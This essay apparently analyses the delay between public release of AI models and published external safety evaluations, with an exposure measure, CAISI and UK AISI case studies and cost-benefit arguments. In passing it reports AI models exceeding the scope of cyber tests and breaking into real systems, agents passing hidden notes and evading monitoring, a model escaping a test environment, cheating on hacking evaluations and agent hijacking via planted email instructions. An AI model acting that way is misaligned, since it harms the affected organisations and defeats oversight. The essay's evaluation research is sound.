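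Most of the hospitals that gave details ran private copies, usually of R1. They used them mainly to support clinical decisions, including diagnosis and treatment recommendations. Neither the App Store chart nor a count of DeepSeek's own users would have shown this use, although the consequences of a wrong answer are much worse in a hospital than in most chats.

Jiang and colleagues found 27 published studies that had tested DeepSeek on clinical cases. Twenty of them appeared after May 2025, by which time some hospitals had been using it for more than three months. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since peer review can delay a finished study for months. Jiang and colleagues also excluded studies based on medical exam questions, which are quicker to run. But they dated each deployment from the hospital's first public announcement, so some hospitals may have started earlier.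 The top 100 hospitals have tended to adopt technology early, so smaller ones may well have been slower.

The hospitals could have tested the model themselves before using it. They clearly stated that they had for 21 of the 58 systems, and gave some results for 13. For five, the hospital named possible risks and what it would do about them. None of the announcements gave details of how the evaluation worked. Other hospitals may have run tests without mentioning them, but the announcements also tended to report better performance and fewer risks than the research did, as one would expect if hospitals mostly published good news.

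Tests like these would count as external evaluation because hospital staff don't work for DeepSeek, but an unpublished test helps only the hospital that ran it.

The US government's evaluation of R1 came out 253 days after the model's release and 232 days after the first hospital's announcement. Several governments had already restricted the app by then.

### Two Kimi models

Most models don't spread like this, even very good ones. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at that point. Its first-month downloads from Hugging Face were only 10% of R1's and less than 5% of those for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

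Those two percentages imply that gpt-oss had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as R1. Yet R1, not gpt-oss, arrived as technology shares fell and a DeepSeek app topped the charts. Press attention is evidently a poor guide to how many people download a model's weights.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, had the opposite problem to K2 Thinking. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, a shortage of chips limits how many people can use it before an evaluation comes out. But Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July so that other companies could run the model on their own hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called this "an amplifying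 effect". After that, Moonshot's subscriber count could stay flat while use of K3 grew quickly elsewhere.

K2 Thinking and K3 came from the same company eight months apart, so a developer's last launch doesn't help much in predicting its next one. An evaluator who wants to start with the models that will spread furthest may have to watch the figures for a few days first.

### Evaluation lag and exposure

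Evaluation lag is the time from a model's public release to the first published external evaluation of a stated kind. The kind must be stated because some external evaluation usually appears quickly. For example, security researchers at Cisco published jailbreak tests of R1 on 31 January 2025. R1's lag was 11 days for a jailbreak test by a private company, and 253 days for a US government evaluation that also covered capability, hijacking and censorship. Quoting either figure without the kind of evaluation can make external evaluators look very fast or very slow.

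The lag also depends on which evaluators count. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That was 34 days after Z.ai released the model. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, published their own tests 46 days after the release, including attempts to get past the model's safeguards. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its assessment on 30 October, 77 days after the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If only the first publication counts, the lag for government tests of hacking ability was 34 days, but for someone who trusts only the Japanese institute it was 77.

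Exposure combines the lag with the number of users. If U(t) is the number of people using the model on day t after its release, and L is the lag in days, then exposure is

E = ∫ U(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = L.

The gap can be measured in user-days, where one user-day is one person using the model on one day. The total is the area under a graph of daily users over time, from the model's release to the publication of the outside safety evaluation.

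Two hypothetical cases show that a shorter lag can come with more exposure. In the first, a new app grows steadily from no users to 30 million over 240 days, and an evaluator publishes the first evaluation at the end of that time. The exposure is the area of a triangle, half of 30 million times 240, which is 3.6 billion user-days. In the second, a company puts a new model into a product that a billion people use every day, and an evaluator publishes the first evaluation a week later. The exposure is the area of a rectangle, one billion times seven, which is 7 billion user-days.

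The second evaluator was 34 times faster, but the exposure was still almost twice as large. The swapped-in model reaches a billion user-days on its first day, while the new app takes about 126 days. To limit exposure to the app's level, the second evaluator would have had to publish within 3.6 days, which is less time than most evaluators in the previous section had before a release.

Exposure also depends on how early users arrive. Suppose the app reaches its 30 million users in the first two weeks and stays at that size until day 240. The lag and the final number of users are the same as before, but exposure rises to just under 7 billion user-days, about as much as for the swapped-in model. For an app that spreads like DeepSeek's, assuming steady growth could understate exposure by nearly half.

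Companies usually publish weekly users. Multiplying that figure by days gives too high an answer because it assumes everyone comes back daily. It is safer to multiply by weeks and call the result user-weeks. A company may also give the new model to only some of the product's users, in which case U(t) should count only those users.

This calculation mostly can't be done for open-weight models, because people who run their own copies don't report their use to anyone. R1's exposure is unknown, even though its lag is known to the day. A reliable count from DeepSeek of the app users who chose R1 would give a lower bound, but it would leave out private copies, including those run by hospitals.

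Exposure measures reach, so a day of recipe requests counts as much as a day of attempts to break into a power company. It also stops at publication, although people can keep using the model afterwards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI warns that once a model's weights are openly released, the developer can't add safeguards or withdraw it.

### How long CAISI took

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are among the few with enough public dates to calculate several lags. Each lag in the table starts on the first day the public could use the model by any route.

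| Model | Released | CAISI published | Lag in days | What the published evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Capability, cost, jailbreaks, hijacking, censorship, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | Capability, cost |
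| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Capability, safeguards, hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking only, preliminary, jointly with UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | Hacking |

The date for V4 Pro comes from *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026), which describes the release as a preview. A preview that anyone can use counts as a public release here, and Willison (2026) wrote the same day, in *DeepSeek V4*, that the model had come out under a standard open licence.

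For two of the models, the gap could also be measured from the release of the weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, so about 20 days passed between their release and CAISI's assessment. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. People waiting to run their own copies could read about the model's hacking ability first, although subscribers had already been using it for a week. Scientific American dates K3's launch to 17 July, a day later than CAISI does, possibly because of time zones. That one-day difference changes the measured gap by about 14%.

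The six lags average 61 days, or 23 days without R1. The four lags from 2026 were 7, 31, 7 and 34 days, in order, so there isn't much sign that CAISI is getting steadily faster or slower.

A lag includes any time when nobody was working on the evaluation. CAISI produced the DeepSeek report in response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed it to evaluate the leading Chinese models. The White House published that plan on 23 July 2025, six months after R1's release, and CAISI's report followed 69 days later. The report also covered R1-0528, an update released in late May, and V3.1, released in August, with lags of about 125 and 40 days. R1's 253-day lag reflects when the US government decided to look at Chinese models more than how fast its testers work.

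There were also delays after testing. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November, so at least 12 of the 36 days between that model's release and the published report came after the month of testing. Part of this time was useful, since the report includes download figures for the model's first full month. The rest may have been spent on writing and approval, which hiring more testers wouldn't shorten.

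The two seven-day reports are also narrower than the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 reports. CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared its costs with those of an American model, but published nothing in that report about V4 Pro's safeguards. The lag before a CAISI evaluation of those safeguards was therefore longer than seven days, and may not have ended. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on one set of hacking tasks and one simulated company network, and explained that K3's hosting had limited the tests they could run. They also learned something about its safeguards in the process. The narrow scope probably made a week possible, but GLM-5.3's assessment was also about hacking and took 34 days, so scope can't be the whole explanation.

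Selection is a more serious problem, because CAISI decided which models to test. All six in the table are Chinese models with open weights, or with open weights on the way. Willison mentions three other large Chinese open-weight models that were already out when V4 appeared (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1), but none of them appears in NIST's list of CAISI's publications. That list doesn't seem to include the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation either, so it may be incomplete. But if CAISI never evaluated those three, their lags have no end date, and an average that covers only finished evaluations will be too short.

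The table doesn't cover American models either. Several of their developers give evaluators access before release, which can reduce the lag to zero. METR published its report on GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released the model, so both the lag and the exposure were zero for METR's kind of evaluation.

### Updates, features and early versions

Models often change after release, although the definition of lag assumes that they don't. On 12 August 2026 a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared on OpenRouter. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, linked to OpenRouter's page because he couldn't find an obvious announcement from DeepSeek. Somebody who looks up "DeepSeek V4 Pro" will find CAISI's May evaluation of the April version and may assume that it describes the current model.

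An update can change a model a lot. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, CAISI scored the original R1 at 16.7% and R1-0528 at 35.5%. A lag should therefore start again when the weights change, even if the name stays the same. This rule is easy enough to apply when the developer publishes the weights or puts a date in the version's name. If a company changes a model on its own servers without announcing it, outsiders may not know that a new lag has begun. They can ask the model the same questions every week and look for a shift in the answers, but a shift might also come from a new filter or, if it is small, from chance.

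Taken literally, this rule would mean a model with weekly updates almost never had a current evaluation. Old results are still some evidence about a slightly changed model, but outsiders can't easily tell how slight the change is. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The Japanese institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞 reported, so the shared base model is a bad reason to rely on CAISI's July assessment and skip a new test.

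New features on an old model need a different rule, because the weights haven't changed and some of the earlier results still hold. Suppose a company lets its chatbot read and send a user's email. This doesn't change the model's knowledge of biology, so the evaluation of that knowledge doesn't need repeating. But the model does need new tests for hijacking, because a stranger can now put instructions in an email that the model will read. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow such malicious instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware, which a chatbot that only writes text can't do. The feature should start a new lag only for hijacking tests, and the exposure should include only the people who have the feature.

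Outside testers who evaluate a model before its release often get an earlier checkpoint, as METR did with GPT-4.5. If they publish on release day, the lag appears to be zero, but nobody outside may have tested the version the public is using. It would be more accurate to record a lag of zero only when the two versions are the same or someone has given a good reason to think the results carry over. Otherwise, the early result is provisional, and the lag for the released version is still growing.

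The usefulness of a provisional result depends on the outcome. More training usually makes a model more capable, so if an early checkpoint could build a working attack, the released model very probably can too, and it might succeed even if the checkpoint failed. Safeguard results carry over less well to the released model, whether the safeguards held or failed.

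## The argument that the gap matters, and the objections

A long evaluation lag doesn't prove that anyone was worse off because of it. The outside testers might have found nothing new, or everyone might have ignored what they found. The argument that the gap matters has four premises:

1. Many people use a model before outsiders report on it.
2. Outsiders find dangers that the developer missed or didn't publish.
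3. An earlier finding would change what the developer, regulators or users do.
4. The gain from an earlier finding outweighs the cost of waiting for it.

Someone could accept the first three claims and still think companies should release models straight away and let outsiders test them afterwards. All four claims also have to be true of the same model and the same danger, so giving a good example of each from a different model doesn't establish the conclusion.

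### Use before evaluation

The argument assumes that people use new models before outside safety evaluations are published. This was true of DeepSeek, which dozens of leading Chinese hospitals had adopted months before the US government published its evaluation of it.

The argument can hold even when a developer gives outsiders access before release, because they usually test for only a few dangers. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and its summary appeared in the model's system card. The summary covered the model's ability to do AI research but not, for example, the quality of its medical advice. METR based the summary mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire.

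However, the number of users may be the wrong measure, since a severe attack takes only one capable person. Attackers look for whichever model can do what they want, and one of them may find a small product within days. The number of users would matter more if users were a random sample of humanity. In that case, if one person in ten million would try to use a model for a serious attack, a product with a thousand users would have a 0.01% chance of including an attacker, while one with 100 million users would include about ten.

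I think this objection is right about attacks, because the risk there depends on whether a capable attacker could get the model before outsiders reported on it. That is usually possible from the first day of a public release. The number of users still matters for harms such as bad advice, which can affect any user.

### What outsiders find

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute provides some of the best recent evidence that outsiders find new dangers. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute reported this on 4 August, eight weeks after METR published a pre-release evaluation focused on the model's capabilities.

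The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Ordinary users would have been unlikely to see the same behaviour. Anthropic also seems not to count Mythos 5 among those general-release models, so the premise about many early users is probably false here. The test itself caused the harm, so more outside testing has its own risks.

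Outsiders can also help without finding anything themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The search missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An outside team would struggle to search at that scale, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's position that outsiders can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it.

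Developers do miss problems in their own safeguards. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. An outside tester who kept sending forbidden questions might have caught the gap, though the case doesn't show that outsiders would have.

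Outsiders sometimes reach a different judgement from much the same facts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a disagreement is useful to know about, but it falls well short of the discovery of a new danger.

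Developers also know about some dangers they haven't published. Outsiders with enough access may learn of them but be unable to disclose them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers couldn't see most of the reasons for them.

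Some of the most serious risks arise before any public release. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the internal test in which this happened, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the company's own use of its models more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from several forms of misalignment.

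In mid-July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. By the definitions in the previous section, that model had no evaluation lag and no exposure, so neither measure would reflect any danger it posed inside the company. Embedded evaluators address this kind of risk better than a longer wait before launch does, though the wait can still help against misuse by the public.

### Who would act on an earlier finding

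Developers do sometimes change their plans for safety reasons. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model on 7 August 2026, after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. It also reports that eleven days later OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and that OpenAI delayed a model release that week for a safety review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a new classifier to monitor them.

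These examples show that companies will accept a delay, but they only weakly support the premise. OpenAI was responding to its own tests and a real break-in, and an external evaluation might not have had the same effect. When Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic released the model anyway. Even an alarming result may not stop a launch. OpenAI labeled Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, still described the model as on track for a wide release.

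A finding can matter without stopping a release, because the developer can strengthen a filter or restrict an ability to vetted customers. It is more likely to do this if the fix takes little work and the model runs on the developer's own servers.

Regulators can act only if they have the power to, and the US framework for testing models before release is voluntary. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with authority to act on them. A law like that would make the premise about action much more plausible. Without one, action on a finding about an American model depends largely on the developer's goodwill or fear of embarrassment.

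Users and foreign governments don't always wait for an evaluation. Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app months before the American results came out, so an earlier report might not have changed their decisions. Most people who download a chatbot will never look at a technical report. An earlier one would probably have been more useful to the hospitals, which were choosing a model for clinical work and had staff who could read it.

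### Learning from real use

OpenAI has long argued for "iterative deployment", which means releasing models gradually and improving them based on what happens. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), it said that research and testing can't predict every way people will use or abuse a model. It also said that society needs time to adjust to more capable systems and can't do so if companies keep them in the laboratory.

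The statistics of rare failures support this. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. Testers who run 10,000 realistic conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it even once. To have a 95% chance, they would need about three million conversations. A product with 100 million daily users gets that many in under an hour if each user has one conversation a day.

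METR has also relied on evidence from after a release. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field of research since its release. METR's own later evaluations also suggested that the model couldn't do so.

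Real use can reveal new abilities as well as rare failures. UK AISI lists outside developments, such as the release of new software for running agents, among the reasons to test a model again. Before launch, testers can't fully anticipate what a model will do with tools that don't exist yet.

But real use reveals a problem only if someone notices it. Users quickly noticed when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Someone using a model to plan an attack has good reason to hide it. A company that monitors its own service may still catch the attempt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, no company would see the attempt.

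The argument also doesn't require releasing a model to everyone at once. With a million users instead of 100 million, the chatbot above would still reach three million conversations in three days. OpenAI's case is therefore a good reason not to keep a model in the laboratory for months, but it does little to justify giving the model to a billion people on the first day.

### What a delay costs

Waiting for an evaluation also keeps a useful product from people. The developer loses money too, and Amodei includes the delay of Mythos among Anthropic's commercially costly safety decisions. The loss to society is harder to measure than lost revenue because it includes, for example, the software flaws that defenders would have found with the model.

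A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose N people would use a product each day, each would get a benefit b per day, and the developer waits d days. The wait costs N × b × d. Let p be the probability that the model has a serious flaw that outsiders would find, and q the probability that the developer would then fix it. If the flaw does an average harm h per user per day, and would last L days in a model released without waiting, then waiting is better when

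p × q × N × h × L > N × b × d.

N appears on both sides and cancels out. For harms that grow in proportion to the number of users, a bigger audience increases the harm during the gap and the benefit lost by waiting by the same proportion. If outsiders are as fast after release as before it, so that L equals d, the condition becomes p × q × h > b. This means the harm that testing is expected to prevent per user must exceed the product's whole benefit to an average user. Few popular products are harmful enough to meet that condition.

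The condition is easier to meet if L is much longer than d, for instance because the developer pays less attention to outside findings after the launch. The condition is a poor guide when the harm falls on people who get no benefit, as when people used Grok's image editing to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. Adding up everyone's gains and losses would then mean weighing the users' amusement against the humiliation of the people pictured, which many people would reasonably refuse to do.

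The number of users doesn't cancel out for an attack on a power grid, for example, because the damage is roughly the same whether the attacker is one of a thousand users or one of a billion. Waiting is better when p × q × H > N × b × d, where H is the expected damage from attacks before a fix. Each extra user adds to the benefit lost by waiting but may add little to H, so waiting is most clearly worthwhile for a dangerous model that few people would use.

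### Whether the tests are good enough

The case for waiting also depends on p, which will be small if testers can't detect the danger even when it's there. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

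Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

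Passing a safety test provides little reassurance if a dangerous model would usually pass it too. Suppose that 5% of new models have some dangerous tendency, and that a test catches it 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 3.6% chance of being dangerous. If the test caught 90% of cases, that chance would be 0.5%. Delaying a product for a month to run the weaker test would make little sense.

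The review was about Anthropic's methods, but outsiders have similar trouble. Before Mythos 5's release, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks ready to use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether a model with a good score on an alignment benchmark has only learned in training to game it.

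This objection is a strong argument against waiting for tests to show that a model is safe, but a weaker one against waiting for tests that could reveal a danger. Even a crude test proves that the safeguards can fail if a jailbreak works, and an attack that the model completes proves that it has the ability. Jurkovic and colleagues' review shows that outsiders can contribute even with little access and no tests, since it found reasons to trust Anthropic's evidence less than its conclusion. The sensible policy is to wait for tests that have a fair chance of finding something and whose results could change the decision. That probably rules out a hurried search for scheming but may well include a week of attacks on a model's safeguards.

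### Three kinds of harm

The premises do better for some harms than for others. Three kinds are worth separating:

- **Harms that grow with the number of users** include emotional reliance on a chatbot and bad medical or financial advice. Each case may be small, but there can be a great many of them.
- **Harms that depend on a dangerous ability being available at all** include cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. One capable person may be enough.
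- **Harms that cannot be undone** come from open weights, which nobody can recall. The damage may be of either kind above.

| Premise | Grows with users | Dangerous ability | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people use the model first | Holds, and the number matters | Often holds, but access by one attacker is enough | Often holds, though nobody can count the users |
| Outsiders find what the developer missed or withheld | Holds for common flaws; real use is better at revealing rare ones | Holds fairly often for hacking and safeguards | Holds, and outsiders need no permission to test |
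| An earlier finding changes what people do | Often holds, because the developer can update the model | Holds if the developer or a regulator can restrict access | Holds mainly before the weights are out; later it mostly helps defenders |
| The gain outweighs the wait | Usually fails | Holds if the danger is severe and the test can detect it | Holds most often, if the model adds a severe danger |

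Holding back a model with a dangerous ability, whether or not its weights would be open, prevents very little if attackers can already get the same ability from another model. But a developer can almost always point to a rival that is nearly as good, so this exception needs evidence from a direct comparison.

### Two imagined products

A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million daily users and a mild flaw. Each week, it gives one user in 100,000 bad health advice that causes a few days of avoidable illness. That harms 1,000 people a week, or 4,000 during a four-week evaluation.

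A hypothetical hacking assistant has only a thousand daily users, but each week there is a 0.5% chance that one of them uses it to shut down hospital computers and disrupt care for a million people. Over four weeks the chance of an attack is about 2%, so the expected number of people affected is about 20,000.

The chatbot has 2.8 billion user-days of exposure in those four weeks, a hundred thousand times the hacking assistant's 28,000. But the hacking assistant affects five times as many people on average, and could harm some of them far more seriously. An evaluator who chose what to test by the number of users would therefore pick the wrong product.

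Holding back the chatbot for four weeks would deprive 25,000 people of it for each person spared a short illness. Even that assumes the testers find the flaw, but a test of 10,000 conversations would probably miss something so rare. The company would do better to release the chatbot gradually, watch for complaints and fix the flaw quickly. This argument depends heavily on the flaw being mild, because if the advice caused 4,000 deaths instead of short illnesses, that would be an excellent reason to wait.

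Waiting looks much better for the hacking assistant. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of discovering what it can do, and the company has a 50% chance of acting on their report. A four-week delay would then spare 5,000 people on average, but a thousand users would have to wait for the assistant. In about 98 out of 100 such cases, no attack would have happened in those four weeks anyway, so the company could complain that it had waited for nothing.

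If the company also planned to publish the assistant's weights, the danger would continue after the evaluation. At the same 0.5% a week, the chance of at least one attack over a year is about 23%, unless defenders repair the flaws the assistant exploits. If testers again have an even chance of discovering the danger, and the company has an even chance of acting on what they find, testing the assistant before publishing the weights would prevent about a quarter of that risk. Testing it afterwards could do little more than warn the hospitals.

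## Evaluating a model within days of its release

When a company won't wait for outside tests, outsiders can run a rapid-response evaluation, starting the day the model is released and publishing results within days or a few weeks. This is especially useful for Chinese models, whose developers rarely publish safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine of the models had a published safety result at or before launch, and another 22 got one later. The companies may have tested more of them privately.

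### What has to be ready beforehand

A week leaves little time to invent tests, so evaluators need a suite of automated ones that already works. They also need other models' scores on the same tests, because a score of 32% means little on its own. UK AISI has 96 short hacking tasks, but it uses a subset of 70 when it wants to compare new models with old ones, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

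Testers who choose their benchmarks after seeing the results can make almost any model look good or bad. To avoid this, CAISI committed to a list of benchmarks before it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Very large open-weight models need powerful data-centre chips, and a wrong setting can make a good model look weak. CAISI checks its set-up by reproducing a score the developer published, such as V4 Pro's result on graduate-level science questions.

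Running an evaluation can be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Skilled staff who can drop their other work when a model appears are probably scarcer than money. They are needed even for automated tests, because UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and a program that only counts successes may count cheating as success. UK AISI has released a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, and another that helps people follow what an agent did.

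The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Automated scores can appear that fast. Artificial Analysis (2026), a private testing company, published results for Kimi K3 one day after its launch. K3 answered 46% of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33% for its predecessor, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 51% compared with 39%. Like most leaderboard results, these didn't cover safeguards.

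### Kimi K3 in seven days

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights.

The agencies' first test was ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets partial credit for each stage of an attack, starting with simple steps such as making the program crash. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. CAISI's own report, published six days earlier, had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the difference.

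The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. K3 could make progress on an attack on Chrome's engine but never finished one.

K3 did better on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

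One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks would be harder, because the simulated network has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody told it to and gave it initial access to the network.

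K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out the simulated attack. As in CAISI's capability tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their outer safeguards. An ordinary customer would have to get past those safeguards, so a less capable model that doesn't refuse may be more useful to some attackers.

The assessment had no results on biology, strangers hijacking agents, or political censorship. The agencies ran only selected hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they didn't describe. The weights weren't public yet, so they couldn't download the model and run it as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. As a result, K3's overall hacking estimate came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' estimates used more tasks and covered more kinds of hacking.

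UK AISI said it would test K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were released. Its blog had listed no follow-up by 25 November, although it may have run the tests without publishing the results, as it did with several open-weight models in 2025.

The July assessment hadn't covered a problem that emerged in August, when K3 escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet during a third party's performance tests. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, raised the incident in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). The July results were still useful, but they would have misled a reader who took them as a general verdict on K3's safety.

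### How scores become an estimate of ability

CAISI combines results from different benchmarks with a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1, a 73% chance at difficulty 0, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Testers don't know the abilities or difficulties at the start, so they collect every model's results on every task and use a computer to find the values that fit them best.

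This makes quick evaluations easier, because a new model doesn't have to attempt every task. If it solves several tasks that most earlier models failed, its ability is probably high. CAISI used this method to estimate V4 Pro's score on 285 hacking challenges from a sample of them.

CAISI reports ability in points. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, equivalent to adding about 2.3 to θ. The table applies this rule to CAISI's scores from the V4 Pro evaluation.

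| Model | CAISI's score | Chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% |

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it predicts that Opus 4.6 will do better than V4 Pro on every task. But V4 Pro scored higher on one set of competition maths problems (97% against 92%) and lower on CAISI's own software benchmark, PortBench (44% against 60%). An overall score hides such differences, which is a problem for anyone who cares about one ability.

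Fewer tasks make the estimate less certain. If a model attempts n equally hard tasks and solves a share p of them, the standard error of θ is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 41 tasks and a success rate of one half, the 95% confidence interval is about ±106 points, so the model's true odds of success could be anywhere from a little more than half to nearly twice the estimate. With 410 tasks, the interval would shrink to about ±34 points. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so K3's interval won't match this example exactly, but it was wider than the other models' for the same reason.

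The skill that a single benchmark measures may also be unrepresentative, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't solve that. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57% to 41%, but GPT-5.5 won on the hacking challenges by 71% to 66%, so which model ranked first depended on the test. K3 might also have ranked differently if the agencies had been able to run the rest of their tests.

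### What a broader evaluation adds

In its week with V4 Pro, CAISI tested a wider range of abilities than the K3 assessment did, but it reported nothing about the model's safeguards. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers choose which results to publish, so this comparison is useful even without safety results.

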